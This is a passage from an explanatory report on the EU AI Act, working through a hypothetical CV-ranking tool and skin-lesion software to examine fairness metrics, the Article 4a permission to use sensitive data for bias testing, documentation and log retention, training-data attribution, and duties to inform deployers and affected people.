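| Share of qualified applicants selected | 53% | 53% |

The tool selects 30% of the men (180 of 600) but only 20% of the women (80 of 400). It therefore fails a test that Tolan and colleagues call demographic parity, which requires equal selection rates. Yet a qualified woman has the same chance of selection as a qualified man, so the tool meets a standard that researchers often call equal opportunity. It also wrongly selects similar shares of unqualified men (6.7%) and unqualified women (5.7%).

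The two measures disagree because half of the men are qualified but only 30% of the women. The selection rate for either group is:

selection rate = q × T + (1 − q) × F

Here q is the share of the group that is qualified, T is the share of qualified applicants the tool selects, and F is the share of unqualified applicants it selects. For men this gives 0.5 × 0.533 + 0.5 × 0.067 = 0.30. For women it gives 0.3 × 0.533 + 0.7 × 0.057 = 0.20.

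If T and F were the same for both sexes, the selection rates would differ by (0.5 − 0.3) × (T − F). That difference is zero only if T equals F, and then the tool is no better than random selection at finding qualified people. More accurate software cannot remove this conflict. As Tolan and colleagues note, other researchers have proved that several measures of fairness cannot all hold at once when the underlying rates differ between groups.

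The tool would have to select 40 more women to raise their selection rate to 30%. If all 40 were qualified, it would select 104 of the 120 qualified women, or 87%, but still 53% of the qualified men. If none were qualified, the rates for qualified applicants would stay equal, but the employer would interview 56 unqualified women and 20 unqualified men.

The example also assumes that the provider knows who is qualified. In practice this information may come from past recruiters, who may have undervalued women. Suppose 60 of the 280 women labelled "unqualified" were in fact qualified, and the tool selected only four of them. It would then have selected 68 of 180 qualified women, or 38%, and the apparent equality would result from faulty labels. The same problem may affect the rearrest figures in Catalonia.

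### How the measures relate to equality law

Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected ground. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice puts people from one group at a particular disadvantage. It is unlawful unless a legitimate aim objectively justifies it and the means are appropriate and necessary. A CV-ranking tool that applies the same criteria to everyone is apparently neutral, so unequal results between groups may be indirect discrimination.

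The selection rates are relevant to whether women are disadvantaged. In the example, the women's rate is two-thirds of the men's. Tolan and colleagues treated ratios outside 0.8 to 1.2 as a sign of discrimination, but they took those limits from US law and noted that the limits had no legal status in Catalonia. The EU directives set no fixed percentage.

The rates for qualified applicants are more relevant to justification. The employer can argue that it wants qualified staff and that the tool finds qualified men and women equally well. This argument depends on how "qualified" is defined. If the tool requires an uninterrupted career, it may class many women who took time off to raise children as unqualified, and the employer would have to show that this criterion is appropriate and necessary for the job. Neither equal rates among "qualified" applicants nor unequal selection rates are therefore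 enough to determine whether a tool is lawful.

Equality law also limits how a provider may correct a bias. A lower pass mark for women would treat applicants differently because of their sex, which is direct discrimination unless it fits within the limited scope for positive action. Removing or changing the criterion that causes the disadvantage, such as a penalty for career breaks, is usually safer. If the employer discriminates, a rejected applicant may be able to claim compensation.

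### Why testing for ethnic bias needs sensitive data

To compare men and women, the provider needs to know each applicant's sex, which data protection law treats as ordinary personal data. The legal position is different if the provider wants to compare ethnic groups. The GDPR generally forbids the processing of "special categories" of personal data. Its list, which appears in the notes to the EU AI Act website's *Article 4a*, covers:

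- health
- ethnicity and race
- religion and philosophical convictions
- political views
- membership of a trade union
- sexual orientation and sex life
- genetic information, and biometric data used to identify a person

Of the six grounds of discrimination in EU equality law, only sex and age fall outside the GDPR's list of sensitive data. Disability is covered because information about it will usually be health data. The AI Act therefore requires providers to look for discrimination on grounds that data protection law normally stops them from recording.

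Even if the CV-ranking tool ignores ethnic origin, it may put an ethnic minority at a disadvantage through postcodes, schools or language skills, and without data on ethnic origin the provider will struggle to notice. Guessing ethnicity from names is unreliable, and the guesses would themselves be sensitive data. Similarly, Buolamwini and Gebru point out that without labels for skin type, nobody can measure how accurate melanoma-detection software is for people with different skin types.

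The GDPR allows exceptions to its ban on processing sensitive data. One is explicit consent, but job applicants may not feel free to refuse, and those who consent may differ from those who refuse. Another allows processing for substantial public interest if it is based on EU or national law. The AI Act provides a legal basis of this kind for finding and correcting bias.

### From Article 10(5) to Article 4a

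Article 10(5) of the 2024 text allowed providers of high-risk systems to process special categories of data "exceptionally", to the extent strictly necessary for detecting and correcting bias under Article 10(2)(f) and (g). The European Union's 2026 amending regulation replaced this provision with a new Article 4a before it was due to apply.

For providers of high-risk systems the substance is the same. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, an overview of the amendments from July 2026, describes the conditions in Article 10(5) as unchanged. There are six, and a provider must meet them all, in addition to the GDPR's own rules:

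1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective for finding and correcting the bias.
2. Technical measures limit re-use of the sensitive data and protect them with state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation, which means replacing names with codes.
3. Only authorised people with a duty of confidentiality have access, under strict controls, and the provider documents that access.
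4. The provider does not transmit or transfer the data to other parties or give them access in any other way.
5. The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
6. The provider's data protection records explain why it strictly needed sensitive data and why other data were not enough.

The first condition rules out some tests on real applicants. The provider of the CV-ranking tool could invent pairs of CVs that are identical except for names typical of different ethnic groups. If the tool scores them differently, the provider has found a bias without using anyone's sensitive data. But this test would not show how the tool treats real applicants, whose schools, addresses and careers may also differ between ethnic groups. To find that out, the provider has a better case for using data on ethnic origin.

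It is harder to settle how much sensitive data is "strictly necessary", and the Act sets no number. In the skin-lesion example, 40 images from a group gave only a rough estimate of the error rate. A provider could reasonably argue that a test this small is useless, and that it therefore needs data from several hundred people in each group.

Read literally, the ban on access by other parties would stop a provider from showing the data to an outside auditor. It would also stop an employer that has collected data on ethnicity under Article 4a from passing them to the tool's provider. The employer could still run the test itself and share only aggregate results, such as the selection rate for each group, as long as the groups are large enough that nobody can identify individual applicants.

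Deleting the data makes it harder to keep checking for bias in software that changes often. Once the provider has corrected a bias and deleted the data, it cannot run the same test on the next version and may have to ask a new group of people for the same information.

Article 4a also lets providers use sensitive data only to detect and correct bias, not for training in general. Photographs of moles with a diagnosis attached are health data if they relate to identifiable patients, so the provider of the skin-lesion software needs another exception, such as explicit consent, to train on them. Article 4a could then allow it to add the patients' ethnic origin for a bias test. The article does not oblige patients or job applicants to disclose anything.

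### Who may test, and who must

The main change in 2026 was Article 4a(2), which extends the permission to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, this includes general-purpose models. The processing must be strictly necessary to deal with the same kinds of bias as in Article 10(2)(f), and all six conditions apply.

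Lawmakers explained in a recital that what deployers do can cause bias. An employer might, for example, set a pass mark that the provider never tested. Bias can also arise in systems outside the high-risk class. The recital's example is software that assesses applications for public permits or licences, where bias could keep certain groups from using public services.

Article 4a(2) "does not create any obligation" to look for bias, so the employer that uses the CV-ranking tool is permitted but not required to test it, whereas the provider will have a duty to do so. The employer must still comply with equality law, and some deployers must also assess how a high-risk system affects fundamental rights.

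While these tests are voluntary, employers have a reason not to run them, because finding a bias may create evidence that rejected applicants can use against them. But if every organisation that used AI had to test for ethnic bias, many more employers and companies would hold data on people's ethnicity, religion and health. A small firm might also have too few applicants for a meaningful result.

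Article 4a has applied since 27 July 2026. It belongs to Chapter I, which contains the Act's general provisions, so the postponement of the high-risk duties does not affect it. Providers of recruitment tools may therefore use sensitive data more than 16 months before their duty to examine data for bias begins, and the provider of the skin-lesion software may do so just over two years before its own duty begins. According to the recital, lawmakers wanted providers to be able to prepare lawfully. If the permission had stayed in Article 10, it would have been postponed too.

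The permission does not seem to cover high-risk AI in products listed in Section B of Annex I, such as cars. The amended Article 2(2) applies only a few provisions to these systems, and Article 4a is not one of them. A carmaker that wanted to use data on ethnicity to check whether its braking system recognises all pedestrians equally well might therefore need a different legal basis.

### What the data protection authorities asked for

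The Commission's proposal of November 2025 was more permissive than the final text. It would have let providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data where "necessary", dropping the word "strictly". For everyone else, the test would have been "necessary and proportionate".

*EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), adopted on 20 January, supports the extension in principle. It was issued by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions. Using sensitive data creates risks for the people whose data a company tests, but an uncorrected bias may harm a much larger group once the system is in use. The two bodies also accepted that no list of high-risk systems could include every system that poses substantial risks.

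Their clearest success was on strict necessity, a standard they wanted to keep for high-risk systems and apply to all others. By 12 February, a compromise draft, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), used "strictly necessary" in its recital on the extension. The final Article 4a uses the same standard in both paragraphs. The law firm Cooley describes this as a return to the threshold the Commission had proposed to relax.

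The EDPB and EDPS also wanted to limit the extension to cases where the likely harm from bias was "sufficiently serious" to justify using sensitive data. The final text names the relevant kinds of harm, as the authorities had asked, but sets no separate threshold for how serious the harm must be. A bias likely to have a minor negative impact on a fundamental right might therefore qualify. The Council's February draft had added that the permission would probably be needed less often outside the high-risk class, but the final recital omits this.

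The authorities had asked for specific examples of systems outside the high-risk class that would justify using sensitive data. Lawmakers gave one, the software for permits and licences. This example shows the type of harm they had in mind but gives little help to someone like the developer of a general-purpose model who wants to know whether a particular test qualifies.

The EDPB and EDPS also objected that the word "may" in the proposal left it unclear whether the duty to look for bias would extend to everyone. They asked for a clear statement if lawmakers intended such a duty, but did not ask for the duty itself. The sentence ruling out any obligation removes the ambiguity.

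Finally, the two bodies stressed that data protection authorities should be the main supervisors of processing under Article 4a. The article does not mention supervision, but it applies in addition to the GDPR, so those authorities keep their existing powers and a company that relies on Article 4a must satisfy both laws. The GDPR may also change, because the Commission proposed amendments to it in November 2025, in the same package as the changes to the AI Act. Parliament and the Council were still negotiating the GDPR amendments in August 2026, according to the law firm White & Case's note *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

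## What records allow a system to be traced back to its training data?

If the CV-ranking tool rejects a qualified applicant, an investigator may want to know whether flawed training data were responsible. That takes records of what the tool did, how the provider built it and which data it learned from. In its white paper, the European Commission proposed that developers of high-risk AI keep three kinds of record:

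- "accurate records" of the data sets for training and testing, including their main characteristics and how the developer selected them
- the data sets themselves, "in certain justified cases"
- documentation of the programming and of the methods for building, testing and validating the system, including, where relevant, steps to ensure safety and avoid prohibited discrimination

A footnote in the white paper gives examples of what the programming records might contain, such as what the model should optimise for. The Commission did not explain which cases would justify keeping the data sets. It also did not list any record of what a system does in use, although it wanted authorities to be able to trace "potentially problematic actions or decisions".

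The European Commission's 2020 white paper gave three reasons for requiring records. The first was to make AI systems traceable. Elsewhere, the paper warned that people harmed by AI might lack the evidence to build a court case. The second reason was easier enforcement. The third was that developers might consider the rules earlier if they knew they would have to document their work. This is plausible, because a gap in the data is cheaper to fix before training than after, but the Commission cited no evidence for it.

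Developers would have to keep the records, and where relevant the data sets, for a "limited, reasonable" period and provide them on request, with trade secrets protected where necessary. The Scottish Government's consultation response, *European Commission white paper on artificial intelligence*, treated the idea as an extension of the GDPR's accountability principle, which requires organisations to be able to show how they comply. It added that detailed rules would need to reflect the complexity of machine learning.

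### The technical documentation

The AI Act puts the descriptions of data and methods in one file, the technical documentation. Under Article 11, the provider must draw it up before selling a high-risk system and keep it up to date. Recital 71, which *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* quotes in its guidance, gives reasons similar to those in the 2020 white paper: tracing systems, checking compliance and monitoring systems in use. It does not repeat the white paper's argument about early incentives.

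Annex IV, as reproduced by Osborne Clarke, sets the minimum content. Point 2(d) deals with training data and requires "datasheets", where relevant, that cover:

- the general nature, scope and main characteristics of the data sets
- their provenance, meaning where they came from
- how the provider obtained and selected the data
- how it labelled them
- how it cleaned them, for example by detecting outliers

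A datasheet for the skin-lesion software might state that three hospitals supplied 48,000 images between 2016 and 2025, and that laboratory results confirmed every melanoma but only 12% of the harmless moles. An assessor could see from this that most of the "harmless" labels are based on a doctor's visual judgement. The Act is more demanding than the white paper, which did not mention provenance, labelling or cleaning.

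The annex also requires the file to identify the system's version and its relation to earlier versions, explain what the system optimises for, and describe any pre-trained components from other companies. The file must include the main characteristics of the validation and testing data, and test reports dated and signed by the people responsible.

The main weakness for tracing is that point 2(d) requires a "general description" of the data sets. Data sets change during development, as the provider removes duplicates, corrects labels or adds data from another hospital. An accurate description of the whole collection may therefore not identify the exact copy used to train a particular version of the system. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* recommends keeping the full "lineage" of models and data sets, meaning linked records of where each came from and how it changed. The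 recommendation is based on international standards such as ISO/IEC 42001, which covers managing AI within an organisation. Annex IV does not expressly require these records.

Smaller companies may provide the Annex IV information in a simplified manner, on a form that the European Commission must create and independent assessors must accept. The original Act gave this option to small and medium-sized enterprises, according to an older version of artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 11* page. In November 2025 the Commission proposed extending it to "small mid-caps", companies that have outgrown that category but have fewer than 750 employees. The European Union adopted the extension in the 2026 amending regulation.

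The simplification changes how companies present the required information but removes no item from Annex IV, so a small provider should still have to describe where its data came from and how it labelled them. Article 11 sets neither a deadline for the form nor a minimum length for the answers, and a two-sentence datasheet would be of little use to an investigator. A company's size is also a poor guide to the harm its software can do, since a start-up with ten employees can sell a ranking tool to hundreds of employers.

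### Logs of the system in use

Article 12 adds automatic event logs, which were not on the Commission's 2020 list of records. High-risk systems must be technically able to keep these logs throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and that help the provider and the deployer monitor it. The duty starts on the same dates as the other high-risk duties, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* page.

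The Act specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification. Those logs must show when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and who verified the result. The Act has no such list for recruitment tools or medical software. If the log of a CV-ranking tool reads "312 CVs ranked, 14:05, no errors", the provider could argue that this is enough to monitor the tool. An authority could reply that Article 12 requires traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose", and that a tool for ranking individuals should record individual scores.

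Commentators read the duty differently. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which sets out a process for investigating AI incidents, takes Article 12 to require enough traceability to reconstruct how the system functioned. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) notes that the Act's rules on documentation and records for high-risk systems use the word "traceability" only once and do not define it. The second, more cautious reading fits the text better because Article 12 does not mention reconstruction.

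*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a bare log may satisfy part of the recording duty and still be useless for oversight. It therefore considers Article 14, on human oversight, a stronger basis for demanding informative records. For example, if a recruiter is supposed to be able to override a system's ranking of applicants, but the log does not show which applicant received which score, the employer will struggle to show that anyone could have overseen the decision.

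The problem is greater for systems made up of several AI agents. One agent might extract qualifications from a CV, another might check them online and a third might rank the applicants. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) warns that no single log then captures the complete decision, because each agent has only part of the evidence. An investigator would need a common identifier for the application in all three logs, and Article 12 does not expressly require one.

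### How long providers must keep the records

Article 18 requires providers to keep the technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. They must also keep the documents on their quality management system, their declaration that the system complies with the Act, and any decisions or approvals from an independent assessor for the same period. If the provider goes bankrupt or closes down, national rules determine how the documents stay available. Because the period doesn't depend on how long the system is used, a clinic could still be using the skin-lesion software after its manufacturer has lawfully destroyed the documents.

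The period for logs is much shorter. Article 19 requires providers to keep logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, with a minimum of six months. Article 26(6) sets the same rule for deployers. Who controls the logs may depend on where the software runs. An employer that installs the ranking tool on its own servers will usually have the logs, while the provider will often have them if it offers the tool as an online service. Banks and other regulated financial institutions keep their logs as part of the records that financial services law already requires.

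| Record | White paper, 2020 | AI Act | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the data sets | Yes | Annex IV, points 2(d) and 2(g) | Ten years |
| Documentation of programming and methods | Yes | Annex IV, mainly point 2 | Ten years |
| The data sets themselves | "In certain justified cases" | No general duty to keep them | None |
| Logs of the system in use | Not listed | Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) | Six months |

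Article 18 does not mention data sets. For most providers, the closest provision is Article 17(1)(f), which requires the quality management system to include procedures for data storage and retention. These procedures must be written, but they could provide for deleting the data a month after training. Article 18 does not mention the trained model either, so a provider that replaces version 4 of its software with version 5 has no express duty to keep a working copy of version 4.

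One could argue that Article 74 implies a duty to keep the data, because it gives authorities access to the data sets, and that right would be of little use if providers could delete them. But Article 18 lists what providers must keep, and a court may hesitate to add to the list. Article 21 gives providers a stronger incentive to keep the data, because they must demonstrate on request that their system complies with the Act. That may be difficult if they no longer have the data and their datasheet contains little detail.

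The 2026 amending regulation introduced one power to make a company keep its data. Under Article 75a(6)(b), the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, may order an operator to retain "all data and documents" needed to assess compliance. The power covers only systems that the AI Office supervises, mainly AI in very large online platforms and search engines, and systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model. It could therefore apply to a CV-ranking tool that the developer of a large language model built on its own model, but normally not to one that an independent recruitment company built on someone else's model, or to the skin-lesion software. An order also cannot preserve anything the company has already deleted.

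Apart from this limited power, the Act therefore dropped the 2020 proposal's requirement that some developers keep their data sets.

### What authorities can inspect

National market surveillance authorities check that products on sale comply with the law. Under Article 74(12) of the AI Act, providers must give them full access to the documentation and to any existing training, validation and testing data sets, as far as the authorities' tasks require it. The authorities can inspect the data remotely where appropriate.

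Source code has more protection. An authority must make a reasoned request and must need the code to assess whether the system complies with the high-risk requirements. It must also have already exhausted the tests and checks possible with the provider's data and documentation, or found them insufficient. Examining data and documentation before code makes technical sense for systems that learn from examples. The ranking tool's code shows how training worked, but the preferences it learned are in the model's parameters.

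If the training data no longer exist, the authority still has the datasheet and the signed test reports, and it can run new tests, such as comparing invented pairs of CVs. This evidence may show that the tool treats groups differently, but not whether the datasheet was accurate or whether faulty labels were the cause. The authority could then order the provider to fix the tool without knowing which part of the data needs correcting.

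An independent body will normally assess the skin-lesion software before it goes on sale, when the training data are more likely to exist. Annex VII gives that body full access to the data sets where its task requires it. If the training data do not meet the Act's standard, the provider must retrain the software before applying again. The provider of the CV-ranking tool assesses its own compliance, so the first outsider to ask for its training data may be an authority investigating a complaint, and the provider may have deleted the data by then.

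### Tracing one rejected applicant

Suppose a provider first sells version 4 of its ranking tool in June 2028. In March 2029 the tool gives a woman 41 points out of 100, and the employer rejects everyone with fewer than 60. She suspects that the tool marked her down for spending two years at home with a child, and she complains to the national authority. The authority tries to work back from her score to the training data:

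1. It asks for the log of her application. If she complains in October 2029, the employer and the provider may already have deleted it, since more than six months have passed. If the log still exists, it may not contain her score or the CV that the tool received.
2. It needs to know which version produced the score. The technical documentation must identify versions, but the Act does not expressly require the log to do so. The authority can compare the date of the rejection with the dates of updates. This works if every employer received version 4 at the same time, but not if the provider was trying out two versions on different applicants.
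3. It looks for the training run, the particular process that produced version 4. Annex IV requires a description of the methods, steps and computing resources. It does not expressly require the provider to identify the exact copy of the data used or to record the random settings that can make two runs differ.
4. It reads the datasheet. This might explain that the tool learned from 200,000 applications to 12 employers between 2015 and 2024, and that the label "suitable" meant that a recruiter had invited the person to an interview. The authority now has good reason to suspect that the tool copied recruiters' habits.
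5. It asks for the applications themselves. If the provider has kept them, the authority can compare people with and without career breaks. If the provider has deleted them, the authority must rely on the general description.

The records most likely to be missing are the log and the training data, at the two ends of the chain. The log may be kept for only six months, and the Act does not guarantee that the data will be kept at all. The documents in between will usually survive, but they describe the system in general, so linking her score to a version of the system, and that version to the exact data set, may require inference.

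The chain is also longer if the provider built its tool on another company's language model. The provider may know very little about the text that trained the underlying model, even if it knows a great deal about the 200,000 applications it added. The model's developer generally has to publish only a summary of that text. An authority that cannot get the information it needs about the model may ask the AI Office for help. Under Article 75(3), the Office must then supply, within 30 days, any information it considers relevant.

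Now suppose the records and data have survived, and 6,000 of the 200,000 applications show a career break. Recruiters invited 10% of those applicants to an interview, and 25% of the others. That would be good evidence of where the tool could have learned to penalise career breaks, but it would not prove that this applicant lost points for hers.

The authority could test her case more directly, without the training data, by submitting her CV to version 4 again with the two-year gap filled by an ordinary job. If the score rose from 41 to 63, the gap would have made the difference between rejection and an interview. The authority would need her CV and a working copy of version 4, but the Act does not expressly require the provider to keep such a copy.

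### Can a score be traced to particular training examples?

A data set's provenance includes who collected it, where and for what purpose. Training data attribution estimates which examples in the data influenced a particular output, and by how much. The Act requires providers to document provenance but does not require attribution, so the provider of a system that scores applicants, for example, need not be able to identify which past applications lowered someone's score.

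The idea behind attribution is simple. Remove one application from the training data, train the tool again and see how the woman's score changes. With 200,000 applications and one hour for each training run, however, testing every application this way would take almost 23 years of computing time. Influence functions, among the most widely studied methods, estimate the result without retraining:

change in score ≈ (1/n) × sᵀ H⁻¹ g

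Here n is the number of training examples. The vectors s and g describe how the woman's score and the model's error on the removed application, respectively, respond to small changes in the model's internal values. The matrix H describes how the average error curves around the values that training produced. Removing the application will have a larger effect on her score if s and g point in related directions after H is used to adjust for this curvature.

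H is difficult to work with because it has one row and one column for every internal value. For a model with 100 million values, H would have 10 quadrillion entries and take up about 40 petabytes at four bytes each. Researchers therefore use approximations. As *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) explains, some methods simplify H, some compress the vectors and others follow the model through its training. Another approach is to retrain the model on random parts of the data.

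One common check of these methods also uses retraining. Researchers train new models on random subsets of the data and test whether the attribution scores predict what those models will do. Results so far do not support relying on any one method. In *DATE-LM*, Jiao (2025) tested existing methods for language models on three tasks: selecting training data, filtering out toxic or biased data, and finding the source of a fact. No method was best at all three, simpler alternatives were sometimes competitive, and results depended on how the researchers set up the task. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* reports similar conflicts in earlier work, where BM25, a standard keyword search that does not examine the model, beat gradient-based methods on some benchmarks and lost to them on others.

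A high score can also be misleading, because an example may score highly for sharing a feature with the query other than the one that matters. For the rejected applicant, a method might return CVs with the same layout or from the same city, and an investigator might wrongly conclude that career breaks played no part. *Under the Influence* (2026) argues that earlier evaluations on language models' pre-training data did not explicitly check whether the highest-scoring examples had the relevant property.

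*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) cites several studies that found influence functions fragile, numerically unstable and inaccurate on larger networks. Influence functions may work better for a small ranking model than for one built on a large language model, but the provider would have to test this on its own system. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever attribution method supports their claim. An authority that receives an attribution analysis should therefore ask the provider which other methods it tried and what results those methods gave.

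Measuring the effect of each past decision separately, even perfectly, might not give the authority the most useful answer. If the tool learned to penalise career breaks from thousands of past decisions, removing any one of them would barely change the woman's score. The authority would learn more by correcting the labels of all 6,000 applications with career breaks, retraining the tool and comparing the scores. Because training involves some randomness, it would need several runs of each version. That is still far less work than 200,000 runs, but it is possible only if the provider has kept the data, the code and the training settings.

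The Act sensibly does not require attribution, because such a requirement would force providers to give answers that may be wrong. Its failure to require better records of data sets and versions is harder to justify, because providers can keep those records with ordinary version control, without solving any open research problems.

The duty to document data under Annex IV does not yet apply, so it is too early to judge how well providers will do it. Wang and Groth's interviews suggest that older data sets will be difficult to document, since some practitioners already had to work out where their data came from. A provider that did not record the origin of its data in 2019 may be unable to write an accurate datasheet in 2027.

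### Trade secrets and the duty to delete

The Act does not let a provider withhold details of its data choices, labelling instructions or code from authorities solely because it regards them as trade secrets. Article 78 requires authorities to keep what they receive confidential, and access to source code is also subject to strict conditions. An independent assessor may also examine the trained model, including its parameters, but only after other reasonable means have failed and subject to the law on trade secrets.

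Confidentiality mainly affects people outside this group. Neither Article 11 nor Article 74 gives the rejected applicant or an independent researcher access to the technical documentation. Under Article 77, as amended in 2026, a national equality body can obtain documents it needs for its work through the market surveillance authority, which must request them from the provider or deployer where necessary. Liability law and court procedure determine whether an applicant can obtain records as evidence.

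Data protection law may require the provider to delete the data that an investigator needs. CVs and photographs of identifiable patients' skin are personal data. Under the GDPR, organisations may keep personal data in identifiable form only as long as their purpose requires, and people can sometimes demand that their data be erased. The AI Act largely leaves these rules unchanged.

Article 18 does not require providers to keep their training data, so they can delete it, and those that want to keep it have more difficulty doing so lawfully. If the Act set a fixed retention period, providers could rely on that legal obligation. Without one, a provider needs another justification for keeping the 200,000 applications, such as checking the tool for errors or defending itself against legal claims, and must decide how long that justification lasts. The white paper's suggestion of a limited retention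 period in justified cases would have given providers a clearer answer, but more people's personal data would have been stored for longer.

The conflict is easier to resolve for logs, because Articles 19 and 26(6) let data protection law override the six-month minimum retention period. The Act also resolves it for sensitive data collected to test for bias, which the provider must delete afterwards.

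There are partial solutions for other training data. A provider can keep an anonymised copy, although a detailed career history may identify someone even without a name. It can also keep a digital fingerprint of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The provider could then prove later that a surviving application was part of the training data for version 4. It could also record which files it had deleted and why. But a fingerprint cannot restore a deleted application, so an authority could not use it to look for bias.

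The Commission and the European Data Protection Board plan joint guidelines on how the AI Act and data protection law interact, according to *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. Providers currently have to set their own retention period for training data, so a recommended period would be particularly useful to them.

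## What must users and affected people be told?

Authorities can demand a provider's technical documentation, but employers and job applicants cannot. In its white paper, the European Commission proposed two duties to inform people outside government. The first was to give clear information about a high-risk system's purpose, the conditions under which it should work as intended and its expected accuracy. This information was meant mainly for deployers, but the Commission thought affected people might find it useful too. The second was to tell people when they are dealing with a machine rather than a human, unless this is immediately obvious.

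Neither the white paper nor the 2021 proposal included a right to an explanation of a decision, although the white paper raised concerns about opaque systems. Parliament added this right to its negotiating position in June 2023, and it became Article 86 of the AI Act.

### Instructions for the deployer

Under Article 13, the provider of a high-risk system must make its operation transparent enough for the deployer to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions for use with the system. According to Osborne Clarke's copy of the Act, these must cover, among other things:

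- the system's intended purpose
- its accuracy, and known or foreseeable circumstances that could reduce it
- foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including risks from misuse
- the measures for human oversight
- the system's expected lifetime, maintenance and updates

The provider must give results for specific groups of people and relevant information about the training data only "when appropriate", and must describe features that help to explain an output only "where applicable". The 2021 proposal required results for the intended groups without this qualification. Providers now have more room to leave these results out, although a provider of skin-lesion software could hardly argue that a dermatologist doesn't need the results for dark skin.

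Article 13 does not require a model whose workings a person can follow step by step. To interpret a score, a recruiter may instead need to know what it measures. If the CV-ranking tool learned from recruiters' past invitations, a score of 41 out of 100 reflects how closely an applicant resembles the people recruiters used to invite.

Accuracy figures need similar care. Article 15(3) requires the provider to declare the system's accuracy and the metrics it used, but the Act does not prescribe a metric. In the earlier example of 1,000 applicants, the ranking tool selected 224 of the 420 qualified people and 36 of the 580 unqualified ones. The provider could truthfully state any of the following:

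- The tool classifies 77% of applicants correctly (768 of 1,000).
- 86% of the people it selects are qualified (224 of 260).
- It misses 47% of qualified applicants (196 of 420).
- 26% of the people it rejects are qualified (196 of 740).

The 77% would look good in a brochure, but an employer deciding whether to reject low scorers automatically needs the 26%.

If the Commission uses its power to limit duties for medical devices, those in Article 13 are an obvious choice, because the Medical Devices Regulation has its own rules on instructions for use.

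### Notice to workers and applicants

Article 26(7) requires an employer to inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before it uses a high-risk system at the workplace. The provision has no exceptions, but it gives workers only information, not a right to object. It would apply if the employer used the ranking tool to choose staff for promotion.

External job applicants may not count as "workers", but Article 26(11) covers them. Deployers must inform people when an Annex III system makes decisions about them or helps to make those decisions. The employer must therefore give this notice even if a recruiter takes the final decision. When the system is used for law enforcement, the EU's data protection directive for police and prosecutors applies instead.

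Article 26(11) does not specify when the notice is due or what else it must contain. Under Recital 93, deployers should also state the system's purpose and the type of decision, and mention the right to an explanation, but recitals are not binding. Timing matters because an applicant who does not know that software scored her has no reason to ask for an explanation.

A patient examined with the skin-lesion software has no equivalent right under the AI Act, because Article 26(11) covers only Annex III uses. She must rely on medical law and data protection law.

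### Chatbots and generated content

The white paper proposed the duty to disclose a machine only for high-risk applications. Article 50 applies whatever the system's risk class.

Providers must design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this would be obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". Systems that the law authorises for fighting crime are also exempt, unless the public uses them to report offences. The duty covers a chatbot that interviews applicants but not the ranking tool, which never communicates with them.

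Providers of AI systems that generate audio, images, video or text must mark the output in a format that software can detect, for example with a hidden watermark. The marking must be as effective and robust as technically feasible, taking cost into account. The duty does not apply where systems only assist with standard editing, leave the user's input substantially unchanged, or are authorised by law to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crimes.

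Deployers owe disclosures that people can actually see or hear:

- **Deep fakes:** The deployer must disclose that AI generated or manipulated the content. For evidently artistic or satirical works, it may do so in a way that does not spoil the work.
- **Published text:** The deployer must disclose AI-generated text that it publishes to inform people about matters of public interest. This does not apply if a human has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility.
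- **Emotion recognition and biometric categorisation:** The deployer must inform the people exposed to the system. (The Act bans some of these systems altogether, including most emotion recognition at work.)

The first two duties do not apply where the law authorises the use to fight crime, and the third has a similar exception. People must receive the information clearly, no later than when they first interact with the system or encounter the content. Article 50 does not entitle a job applicant to a visible label on a rejection email written by AI, because the employer has not published the email to inform the public.

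*Digital Omnibus on AI*, the law firm Cobalt's note on the 2026 amendments, reports that the Commission has published guidelines on Article 50. A voluntary code of practice also covers the marking of AI-generated content.

### The public database

The Commission's 2021 proposal introduced a public register of high-risk systems, which the white paper had not proposed. Article 49 of the Act now requires providers to register themselves and their Annex III systems in an EU database before sale. Under Annex VIII, an entry includes the system's purpose, a short description of its inputs and operating logic, and the instructions for use. A rejected job applicant could therefore read the accuracy figures that the provider wrote for employers in those instructions.

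She would first have to know which tool the employer used. Public authorities must register their use of a high-risk system, but private employers do not have to, and Article 26(11) does not expressly require an employer to name the product.

Systems for law enforcement, migration and border control go into a section closed to the public, and member states register critical infrastructure systems nationally. Article 49 does not cover systems that are high-risk only through the product route, such as the skin-lesion software.

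In 2026, the European Union shortened the database entry for systems that providers consider exempt under Article 6(3). Providers must still state which condition for exemption they rely on, but they no longer have to summarise their reasons or list the member states where they sell the system. The public cannot request the full assessment.

### The right to an explanation

Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The deployer owes the explanation to the affected person, who has to ask for it. Three conditions apply:

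1. The deployer took the decision on the basis of the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III.
2. The decision has legal effects or affects the person similarly significantly.
3. The person considers that this has an adverse impact on their health, safety or fundamental rights.

The third condition depends on the person's own view, so a job applicant does not have to prove discrimination before asking why the employer rejected her. The right does not cover critical infrastructure systems, and EU or national law may create further exceptions. It applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide it.

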